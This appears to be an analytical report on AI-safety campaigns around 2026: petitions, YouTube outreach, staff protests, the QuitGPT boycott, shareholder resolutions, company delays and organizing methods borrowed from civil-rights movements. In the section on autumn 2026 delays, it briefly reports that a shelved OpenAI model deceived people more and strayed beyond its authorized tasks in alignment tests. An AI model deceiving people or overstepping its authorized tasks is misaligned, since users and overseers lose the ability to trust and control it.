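If this carries over to AI groups, they should ask a new supporter to email an MP before asking for a public post. But it may not carry over well. Giving a few cents within minutes is a much smaller commitment than volunteering for months, and people who fear that AI will kill them presumably feel closely connected to the cause already.

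In *The Structure of Online Activism*, Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014) studied more than a million people who had joined a Facebook campaign to save Darfur, the region of Sudan where a government campaign killed hundreds of thousands. Over 99% never donated through the Facebook campaign, and 72% never recruited anyone. A small number of members accounted for most of the activity. The study shows that a membership total can far exceed the number of active members. It doesn't show that joining made anyone less active, because most of these people might have done nothing without Facebook.

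The surge gave PauseAI UK a rare chance to test whether doing a small task first makes new supporters more likely to attend a call. It could have asked a random half of them to do a five-minute task before inviting them, and invited the other half immediately. With 10,000 people in each half, it could have reliably detected a rise in attendance from 2% to about 2.6%. Collecting that much data at a street stall would take decades, but a group with a big mailing list can do it in a week.

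### Why most petitions stop growing

In September, some people started their own petitions on Resistbot, an American service that sends letters to Congress for people who sign by text message. One user's appeal to the Senate, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, began on 10 September and had 645 signers by the 18th. *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* began the same day and had 233 by the 16th. A third petition, *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late*, had 1,394 by 19 October.

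These are tiny numbers beside 169 million views, but they are normal for petitions. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2017), in *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing*, tracked 20,000 petitions on a British government website hour by hour. More than 99% never reached 10,000 signatures, and only about one in a thousand reached 100,000. Their model of growth is roughly:

new signatures this hour = signatures so far × outreach factor

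The outreach factor reflects how many new signers each existing signer brings in. A petition with 200 signatures and a factor of 0.5 gains 100 more in the next hour. If the factor then falls to 0.01, the 300 signatures bring in three more. On the British site, the factor fell to almost nothing within about ten hours, so a petition's outcome was nearly settled after a day or two.

A group needs its supporters ready to sign before it publishes a petition. If 2% of a list of 200,000 supporters signed on the first day, the petition would start with 4,000 signatures, whereas an individual can ask only friends and followers. Resistbot users can also pay to have a petition texted to potential signers.

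Working quickly leads to mistakes. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covered the next decade, to about 2036. The *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* petition shortened that period to the end of this decade and attributed the figure to Coxon's warning. Every signer sends the error to Congress, where a staffer who checks it may trust the rest of the letter less.

### Paying for an audience

Groups can pay people who already have an audience instead of waiting for another resignation to draw attention. ControlAI has worked with YouTube creators, who explain the risk in their own style and send viewers to its contact tool. Other advocates are unpaid. Maxime Fournes, now PauseAI's chief executive, spent two years working full-time without pay, mostly for its French chapter, and argued about AI risk on French YouTube during that time.

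Views are a bad measure of what AI safety videos achieve, especially short ones, where a few seconds can count as a view. In *How Cost-Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) estimated minutes watched per dollar, adjusted for who the viewers were and how well each video conveyed the message. This is fairer to long videos, but the adjustments depend on judgment, and watch time doesn't show whether viewers went on to act.

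A campaign can get a more useful figure by calculating the cost per person who completes the final step. In a hypothetical example, a creator charges $5,000 for a video that gets 200,000 views.

| Step | Invented rate | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the video | | 200,000 | $0.025 |
| Visits the group's page | 1 in 200 | 1,000 | $5 |
| Leaves an email address | 30% | 300 | $17 |
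| Completes a task | 5% | 15 | $333 |

Paying $333 for each person who sends one email looks expensive, even though each viewer costs only two and a half cents. The money would be well spent if one of the 15 people who sent an email became a regular volunteer. A short clip might reach five times as many viewers and still bring in fewer people, because viewers swipe to the next clip instead of following a link. A group could measure the real rates by giving each creator a separate link, as with QR codes on flyers.

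### Platforms, burnout and anger

Many of the sites where these groups recruit belong to the companies they campaign against. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and X has the same owner as xAI. A routine change in how a site ranks videos can halve a group's audience overnight, even if the company isn't censoring anyone. An email list is safer because the group can move it to another provider. PauseAI is also taking ownership of the web domains and social media accounts that its chapters use, so that departing volunteers can't take an audience with them.

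Burnout is harder to prevent online, where the work continues at all hours. Moderators may spend their evenings answering people who have just concluded that their children could die, and often share that fear. Set hours and shifts would help, but a chapter with 20 core volunteers has few people to cover them.

Online arguments about AI are also often toxic. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, used a language model to label posts in 25 Reddit communities. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30% of posts were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. Both sides wrote toxic posts, and about two-thirds of those in pro-AI communities attacked AI's opponents. Within a given community, people who posted about taking action against AI were less likely than others to be toxic.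 The study didn't measure AI safety groups, but it covered the places where many of their recruits have been talking about AI.

Leaders can cause trouble too. One person who works in AI safety says that the head of PauseAI US has repeatedly attacked him on X, and that such posts make it hard for others to work with her organization. Another reader went through her posts and liked much of them. Threats are far more serious. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that it linked to a man who had been involved with StopAI. The group said he was no longer a member. Anyone can join an open chat server, so a group needs moderators who will remove threats and report them to the police, especially during a surge.

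Anger about AI in general can also crowd out a group's own demand. By June 2026, artists and others worried about copyright and jobs were moving from social media complaints to organized campaigns, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026). A founder of PauseAI's Australian chapter estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The chapter accepts them but keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction.

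Some critics argue that more skilled political operators could take control of a large group of worried people. AI companies might, for example, win support for a "pause" that exempts their own research. PauseAI's leaders reply that public anger will grow with or without them, and that a clear demand and a trained membership make that anger harder to redirect. They can also withdraw a chapter's right to use the PauseAI name.

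Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes Firebell, a group that would try to prevent drift by fixing its message from the start. Members would join by endorsing one statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency. They would then "make noise" by talking to family, posting online, wearing bell earrings or ringing bells across a city at eight each evening. These acts are mostly public, and public acts did less to encourage further help in the poppy experiment, though here the whole purpose is to spread the word. Grace also suggests leaderboards for members who bring in others. The leaderboards should count only recruits who are still active a few months later, because otherwise the easiest way to win would be to sign up people who never do anything.

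## Pressure on AI companies through staff, customers and shareholders

Campaigners can try to get AI companies to change course without waiting for legislation. These companies depend on their staff, customers and shareholders. Volunteers may be customers, but they are seldom employees or shareholders, so they mostly have to persuade people who are.

### Letters, refusals and resignations by staff

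Employees have the most power when a company can't easily replace them. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that AI researchers can influence their employers partly because their skills are in high demand and short supply. OpenAI's staff showed this power in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. He was back within five days. But the employees used their power to restore Altman rather than to slow him down, and many of them stood to lose money on a planned share sale if the company collapsed.

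The usual precedent for protest by tech workers is the campaign by Google employees against Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to analyze drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel its work on the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract and then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

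Google gave up very little, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first and its parent company took in more than $100 billion a year. Palantir took on work for Maven, so the program continued without Google. The victory also didn't last. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons. Reis writes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years.

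Letters alone have achieved less since then. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter warning that the company was developing AI too fast, and its plans have not visibly changed. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after months of protests by staff, but its president, Brad Smith, credited reporting by The Guardian, which had given the company specific evidence of misuse to check.

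The largest recent dispute began when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its limits on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and in late February 2026 the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon anyway, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the deal.

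Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. The letter probably helped, but he also faced bad press and a customer boycott that week. Anthropic got relief from a federal court, which ruled in August that the Pentagon's label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

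Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached far more people than any of these letters. It doesn't seem to have cost the company much money, since investors bought its shares in a record stock offering ten weeks later. But it led the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say publicly that he mostly agreed with the criticism. A letter about a contract can't produce that kind of public agreement, which may be the most useful thing an employee can give a campaign.

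Staff may lose influence as AI does more of the research and coding, since each departure will matter less. Many also own shares that could be worth a fortune. Volunteers can't change this, but they can make it easier to speak out by introducing worried employees to a lawyer, a journalist or someone who has already left. One way to meet these employees is to picket their offices. Groups could also talk to students before they accept jobs, when they have less to lose by saying no.

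### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, which urges people to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, spread in early February 2026. It was not an AI safety campaign. FNNews (2026) reports that its organizers promised to continue until OpenAI's leaders pledged to stop funding President Trump, the Republican Party and tech super PACs. They also objected to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model.

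The number of participants claimed by QuitGPT's organizers grew quickly. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports 17,000 signed pledges. By mid-February the figure was 700,000, though Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* notes that nobody had independently verified it. After OpenAI's Pentagon contract it passed 1.5 million, according to Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and then 2.5 million. *Raving Against the Machine* credits the campaign with more than four million cancellations.

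Most of these figures don't measure cancellations. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* says the 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. In a forum discussion, *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, one reader found several boxes to tick on the campaign's website, only one of them for having cancelled a subscription. The counter appeared to include anyone who ticked any box.

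Independent data show a real but possibly brief reaction. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT on 28 February were almost four times the previous day's. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. But deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and a fourfold jump in one day's uninstalls could still be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered more than 900 million a week. In late September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion across its products. The user base clearly wasn't shrinking, though it might have grown faster without the boycott.

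The boycott probably cost OpenAI very little money. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* works through a case in which 10 million people leave, of whom 5% were paying:

10,000,000 × 5% × $20 a month = $10 million a month

Over the ten months left in 2026, that would be $100 million, or 0.33% of OpenAI's revenue target of about $30 billion. The 5% is the most doubtful number, because people who join a subscription boycott are more likely than average to have a subscription. If all 1.5 million participants claimed in early March had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would have lost $300 million over the same period, or 1% of the target.

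As the same forum reader pointed out, users who never paid may even save OpenAI money by leaving, because the company no longer has to run its models for them. Their leaving hurts OpenAI mainly if it worries investors or makes the product look unfashionable.

OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract, which was one of the boycotters' complaints, but there is no sign that its leaders made the pledge about political donations. Changing the contract was a smaller concession, and staff were also angry about the contract.

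Another problem for groups that want a pause was that the boycott encouraged people to switch to Claude or Google's Gemini, whose makers are also racing to build more powerful models. A boycott meant to slow AI would have to ask people to leave all the leading companies, or state what a company could do to win customers back. The second option is easier to organize. For instance, customers could agree to return to whichever company first published a binding commitment to a conditional pause.

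### Shareholder resolutions

A federal regulation called Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders in American public companies put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Shareholders qualify if they have owned $25,000 of shares for a year or $2,000 for three years. These votes are usually advisory, so the board doesn't have to act on a proposal that wins.

None of the big AI proposals has come close to passing. At Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta, average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Over the same period, the number of AI proposals rose to at least ten a year.

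The results at Alphabet and Meta are hard to interpret because their founders hold special shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 53% of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% at Meta. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how everyone else voted by assuming that the holders of all the ten-vote shares voted against each shareholder proposal and subtracting those votes. Microsoft has no such shares, and its figures below come from its official published results.

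| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support | Estimated support without the special shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight by the board's audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 4.6% |
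| Meta, 2026 | Report on risks of misusing data in AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 13.4% | Not applicable |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights checks on customers | 26.3% | Not applicable |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.8% | Not applicable |

The Meta estimate is rough. It is 10.2% divided by the 39.2% of votes that Zuckerberg doesn't control. The Alphabet estimates are the highest possible, because if any special shares went unvoted, more of the opposition came from ordinary shareholders. Even so, a proposal that won only 12% of the vote may have had the support of a third of outside investors. It still couldn't have passed, because the ordinary voting shares carry only 41% of the votes at Alphabet.

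The table includes no proposal for a company to slow down. The most popular AI proposal at Alphabet came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group worried about how companies obtain and use data. A similar proposal won 36.2% of the vote at an earlier Microsoft meeting, according to PRI's *MICROSOFT CORPORATION*, so support at Microsoft has fallen by more than half. Investors seem most willing to back requests for information about familiar legal or financial risks. Supporting a pause would mean voting against the growth they invested for.

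The human rights vote at Microsoft was stronger partly because it concerned something specific. GeekWire notes that it followed the summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. The sponsors have refiled the proposal, about whether customers are misusing Microsoft's AI and cloud services, for the annual meeting on 8 December 2026. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, reports that the filers now own more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. A clearly higher vote this time would suggest that persistence works.

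A defeated proposal can sometimes get a company to act, but this effect is also easy to overstate. When Alphabet's board opposed the audit committee proposal, it pointed to a risk committee it had created in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this the one case where a proposal led the company to act, but the board may well have created the committee before it received the proposal.

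Shareholders may soon lose the ability to put proposals on company ballots. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, which gives them that ability. According to Ballotpedia, this would leave disputes over proposals to the states where companies are incorporated. SEC staff have already stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* by Keel, May and Pustulka. Four of the twelve proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did.

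Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, which has filed the same demand at Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). AI safety groups could make the same demand, since many kinds of investors want to keep this right.

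### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's plans

Until recently nobody could file a shareholder resolution at Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that AI safety groups criticize most, because neither sold shares to the public. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, when it was valued at $852 billion, but it doesn't seem to have listed by early December.

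Buying Anthropic's shares gives campaigners very little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is owned through a company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders. An independent trust elects a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. But if most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the way the public voted.

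Shareholder proposals are also slow. A volunteer who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day couldn't file one under the current rule until November 2027, so the vote probably wouldn't happen until the 2028 annual meeting. That is a long time to wait for a nonbinding vote for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

However, the same structure protects the company from shareholders who want it to move faster. If the founders and the trust decide on a pause, ordinary investors can't vote it down. Campaigners therefore have more reason to persuade the seven founders and a handful of trustees than to collect shareholders' votes.

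### Protests, boycotts and share prices

Research on older campaigns suggests that companies respond more to bad publicity than to lost sales. King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs*, studied protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. They used a method called an event study:

1. Measure how a company's share price normally moves with the whole market.
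2. Use this to predict what the price should have done around the day of the protest.
3. Subtract the prediction from what the price actually did.

The difference, called the abnormal return, averaged roughly -0.4% to -1%. Protests about workers or consumers did more damage than others, as did protests with more press coverage. Companies that the press had already covered heavily were less vulnerable, perhaps because investors had plenty of other information about them.

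At Anthropic's opening value, a fall of that size would be $6 billion to $15 billion. But King and Soule's results suggest the effect would be smaller for AI companies, because they get some of the heaviest media coverage in the world. The study also included only protests reported in a national newspaper, which excludes most pickets. And a company loses no cash when its shares fall. Large technology shares often move by 1% in a day without any news, so a group shouldn't claim credit for a drop after a single protest.

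King later took a similar approach to boycotts in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), which covers boycotts of American companies reported in major newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Somewhere between a quarter and two-fifths won at least a partial concession. Companies were more likely to give in when the boycott got a lot of press attention and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. In related work, he found that the target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage.

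These success rates don't apply to the average boycott, because newspapers ignore most boycotts. The rates also count partial concessions, such as ending an advertisement or dropping a supplier, which are much easier to grant than a halt to a company's main business. The finding about reputation is more useful, because it suggests pressing a company just after an embarrassment, as happened to OpenAI in the week of the Pentagon contract, and asking for something it can grant quickly.

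### Did the DeepMind letter change Google's policy?

PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind is the best case for checking whether a campaign changed an AI company's behavior, because its complaint was narrow and Google later did something close to what the signatories wanted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google signs safety commitments at the Seoul summit |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled "experimental", without a safety report |
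| April 2025 | Google publishes a short report |
| June 2025 | PauseAI holds its mock trial outside DeepMind's office |
| July 2025 | Google says it will sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models |
| August 2025 | More than 60 British politicians sign PauseAI UK's letter |
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro, after giving the UK AI Security Institute early access |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind and the British government announce a wider partnership |

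The order of events fits the idea that the letter worked, and so does Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro, in which it named several outside firms that had assessed the model. PauseAI had specifically asked Google to name its testers. The signatories were also politicians in the country where DeepMind has its headquarters, and the company needs their goodwill.

But there are other plausible explanations. A month before the letter, Google had agreed to the European code, under which companies are expected to get outside evaluations of their riskiest models. The partnership announced in December must have taken time to negotiate, and early access may have been part of those talks. Journalists had been criticizing the missing report since the spring. Google may also have treated the two releases differently because it considered one an experiment and the other a finished product. Finally, a company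 has more reason to want outside tests when a model is more capable.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what Google would have done anyway. If the letter could only have made early access more likely, the chance that it made the difference is:

(chance of access with the letter − chance without it) ÷ chance with it

Suppose the chance of early access was 80% with the letter. If it would have been 60% without the letter, there is a 25% chance that the letter made the difference, and if it would have been 20%, there is a 75% chance. These numbers are invented, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. But Google had so many other reasons to cooperate that 25% is more believable than 75%.

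The most useful evidence would be the date on which Google and the institute began arranging the test. If they had agreed on it by July, the letter can't have caused it. If Google first offered access in September and its staff had circulated the letter, there would be a strong case that the letter led to the test. PauseAI UK could file a freedom of information request for the date, since the institute is part of a government department. The department might refuse to release the emails on commercial grounds but still confirm when the talks began. It would also help to know which earlier models Google had shared before release. If it usually shared them, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a lapse, and Google may just have returned to its usual practice.

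Groups could make the next case easier to judge by recording beforehand how likely they think the company is to do what they want without pressure. Their estimates would be imperfect, but nobody could adjust them after the outcome is known.

### The delays of autumn 2026

The same questions apply to two larger decisions. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October. The company's reason, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), was that the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

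Campaigners probably deserve little credit for this. The Hugging Face hack two months earlier had already led fifteen attorneys general to demand changes. A company under that pressure would probably hold back a model that failed its own tests even without protests, so the chance without the campaign, in the calculation above, was already high. Campaigners may have had some influence earlier by helping to make such tests normal, but that is much harder to trace. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

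Anthropic's decision is more open to interpretation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which leaves more room for pressure to have played a part.

The announcement came 18 days after four nonprofits sued to freeze new models, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, and less than three months after Coxon's resignation. Amodei had already called in September for companies to slow down. Of these possible influences, pressure from staff seems the most likely, because the company's leaders had publicly accepted much of what Coxon said. But Amodei may have held these views for years and acted once rivals, regulators and the company's finances allowed it. He may also have hoped to prevent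 stricter laws.

Internal messages would help settle the question, especially any from before September that discuss a delay. Outsiders might eventually see some through lawsuits, since OpenAI and Anthropic are now defendants. Statements from Anthropic's staff about whether and when they asked for a delay would also help.

Even if campaigns deserved full credit for the six-week delay, its benefit might be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is this small because the company's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors keep going. No campaign had asked for a six-week delay at one company.

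### Pressing the more cautious company

Critics of these campaigns worry that succeeding could make matters worse. The company most likely to respond to pressure is the one that already takes the danger seriously, and if it slows down while the others don't, the lead passes to companies that care less about safety.

The objection is strongest against demands that one company stop alone. It also applies to boycotts and resignations, which can move money and skilled people to a rival. Resignations by researchers who worry about safety may also leave a company with staff who are less concerned about it.

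Stop the AI Race answers the objection that a company would fall behind by pausing alone by asking each company only to promise to pause if the others do. The group also marched past three companies' offices instead of singling one out. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind partly met the demand in January 2026, when he told an interviewer in Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

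A promise that takes effect only when every company has made it deals with the competitive problem, but companies can make it without changing anything until the last one agrees. The least cautious company can therefore block the whole arrangement by saying nothing. Hassabis's version is weaker still, because it also requires countries to agree.

Activists can reply that a promise would still be useful to legislators, who often hear that the industry can't accept a pause. If three chief executives had said in writing that they would stop under a binding agreement, a company lobbying against such an agreement would have to explain why its position was different. Activists also question how much special treatment a cautious company deserves. Anthropic builds some of the most powerful models in the world, and its competitors have to keep up with it.

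The objection is also weaker against demands for openness. Giving a government institute early access to a model takes some staff time and perhaps a few weeks, which is unlikely to decide who leads. If the DeepMind letter did change Google's mind, it hardly weakened Google's position. Such demands are the safest to make of a single company, although they fall far short of a pause.

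## Organizing methods taken from climate and civil rights campaigns

A grassroots group depends on recruiting and keeping many people, because volunteers can't withhold skilled labor or millions of dollars in sales. AI safety groups have borrowed much of their approach from the civil rights and climate movements. Some of their organizers come from climate campaigns, and others have learned the methods from books.

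### Four roles in one movement

Bill Moyer worked on Martin Luther King's campaign against housing segregation in Chicago and later trained opponents of nuclear power. He argued that a movement needs people in four roles, and that it tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the rest. PauseAI's leaders apply his scheme to AI roughly as follows.

| Role | What people in it do | AI example |
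|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Make the concern seem normal and respectable | Science educators, and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton |
| Reformer | Work inside institutions on policy | ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Change agent | Organize and train the public | PauseAI |
| Rebel | Force the issue into view through defiance | Groups that build on general anger about AI |

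PauseAI uses the scheme to explain why it leaves most policy drafting to others. It holds protests to show how many ordinary people care, not to defy the authorities, though its leaders expect most readers to see it as a rebel group.

Nobody seems to have tested whether movements that fill all four roles win more often. The scheme is also so flexible that almost any group can use it to call itself indispensable. PauseAI's leaders said while fundraising that the change agent's work is badly underfunded, but they also estimated ControlAI's budget at about ten times their own, which supports the claim. In practice the roles overlap. For example, PauseAI's British chapter did a reformer's work when it drafted speeches for MPs.

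### Organizers who train organizers

In the 1940s, Ella Baker ran the network of local branches of the NAACP, the oldest large American civil rights organization. In 1960 she helped students found their own group. She distrusted movements that relied on one famous leader and taught local people to run campaigns themselves.

PauseAI's version of this is "recursive organising", in which each organizer trains others who can then train more. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with the founders of a new local group, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers. The group then joins a monthly call with other local groups. If its leader moves away, the national chapter tries to keep the group going.

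This growth depends on how many organizers stay. Suppose a chapter has 20 organizers, each of them trains one more person every six months, and a quarter of the total then quit. The number grows by half every six months and reaches about 228 after three years. If half quit each time, the chapter still has 20 organizers after three years. A chapter that loses people this quickly should find out why they leave before it trains more.

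The political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilizing people (getting as many as possible to take an action) from organizing them (developing their ability to lead). For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), she compared more and less active local chapters of two American associations and found that the most active ones did both. Her comparison doesn't prove that developing leaders made those chapters active, because a chapter that already has capable members will find it easier to give them responsibility.

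ControlAI's email tool mobilizes people, while PauseAI UK's project platform is meant to develop their skills. Each group could benefit from more of the other's approach. Most people on ControlAI's large mailing list have probably never run a meeting, and PauseAI UK had too few trained volunteers to welcome everyone who signed up in September 2026.

### Recruiting through friends

In 1964, the Freedom Summer campaign took about a thousand volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the applicants who took part with those who withdrew. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who took part were more likely to have friends who were also going and to have been activists before.

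PauseAI's leaders cite McAdam's study as a reason to spread their message through members' own friends and colleagues. But nearly everyone who applied was already committed, so the applicants' convictions varied too little to show whether friends matter more than beliefs among the general public. The results suggest that friends help determine which believers act. This matters to PauseAI UK because few of its September sign-ups came to the November rally.

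Freedom Summer was also much more dangerous than a rally in London. Three civil rights workers were murdered as it began, and a student might well have needed a friend's company to get on the bus after that. McAdam's finding probably applies better to volunteers who are thinking of quitting a job or risking arrest than to people attending a rally.

Friends also tend to be alike, so a group that starts among programmers in London and San Francisco will mostly recruit other programmers and eventually run out of them. Black churches helped the civil rights movement avoid this problem by bringing in whole congregations, whose members varied in age and occupation. AI safety groups have no similar institution of their own.

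### One name for many chapters

All PauseAI chapters adopt the same values, mission statement, public positions and code of conduct, which they may add to but not contradict. Chapters mostly choose their own activities, but they refer important press requests to the international team, which can revoke a chapter's license to use the PauseAI name.

Extinction Rebellion's experience shows why a group might want that power. The group let anyone who accepted its principles act in its name. In October 2019, a few activists climbed onto a London commuter train during rush hour, although many other members had objected to the plan, and angry passengers dragged them off. Under PauseAI's rules, the international team could have expelled the chapter responsible, but only after pictures of the incident had spread worldwide. Expelling the chapter might also have driven away its members, who know their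 local organizer much better than they know the international team.

The license doesn't solve the problem of PauseAI US, an independent organization that outsiders often confuse with PauseAI.

The federation helps chapters learn from each other. An Australian volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would consider a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. At a meeting of national chapters, a representative with experience in climate advocacy warned within minutes that AI companies could set up a sham scheme to look responsible, and gave examples of polluters doing the same. Chapters can also survive without central support. A director of the Australian chapter said its volunteers would carry on if the international organization ran out of money.

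### Being ready for a surge

Mark and Paul Engler, who write about protest movements, use the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" for a sudden rush of people into a movement after a dramatic event. PauseAI's leaders expect such moments to decide whether a pause happens.

The Montgomery bus boycott shows how preparation can help a campaign act quickly. Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks on a Thursday evening in December 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. A local organization of Black women had been considering a boycott for more than a year. Its president, Jo Ann Robinson, stayed up that night printing tens of thousands of leaflets, and by Monday most Black passengers were staying off the buses.

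Those passengers could hurt the bus company on the first day by walking to work. AI groups had nothing as effective to offer in September 2026. PauseAI UK held a picket within a week and a rally in November, but neither put much pressure on an AI company or the government. A group preparing for the next surge should look for a first task that would put pressure on one of them.

The event that starts a surge may have little to do with a group's main concern. European opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in the late 1990s, during the scare over mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic engineering. An AI safety group might get its next recruits from a scandal over AI's effects on children or jobs. People also easily forget the groups that prepared for a surge that never came.

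### Irreplaceable's walkout

Irreplaceable is the most ambitious recent attempt to apply these methods to AI. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. They launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to get Congress to regulate the technology.

The launch came shortly before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the September surge, and Irreplaceable held its national walkout six weeks later. Irreplaceable at first asked people to sign up and promised to tell them the nearest site. It later invited anyone to host a walkout, and its list of partner organizations grew from 18 to 22. Letting anyone host reaches many places quickly, because each host finds a location and invites people they know.

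KQED reported rallies on 20 October across 50 cities and college campuses, including some in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke there. Students in the Boston area had planned a mass walkout (Boston 25 News, *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, 2026).

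Nobody seems to have published a national turnout figure. If all 50 sites had drawn 24 people, as San Francisco did, the total would have been 1,200, about the same as the highest estimate for PauseAI's London rally. An average of 200 would have made it 10,000. San Francisco's turnout may have been unusually small, since many of the other sites were campuses, where people only had to leave a classroom. But two dozen is a poor result in the city where most of the leading American AI companies are based, especially so soon after Coxon's posts reached a huge audience.

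Irreplaceable also has partners with large memberships, including National Nurses United, which represents more than 200,000 nurses. If 1% of those nurses had walked out, the walkout would have had over 2,000 more people. But an organization can join a list of partners with one email, so being listed doesn't show that it asked its members to do anything.

The walkout comes from labor strikes and the school strikes for the climate. A factory strike works because the employer can't produce anything without the workers. OpenAI loses nothing when a student leaves a lecture, so a student walkout can help only by attracting attention or recruits. Unions have more direct options. For example, nurses can bargain with hospitals over how the hospitals use AI.

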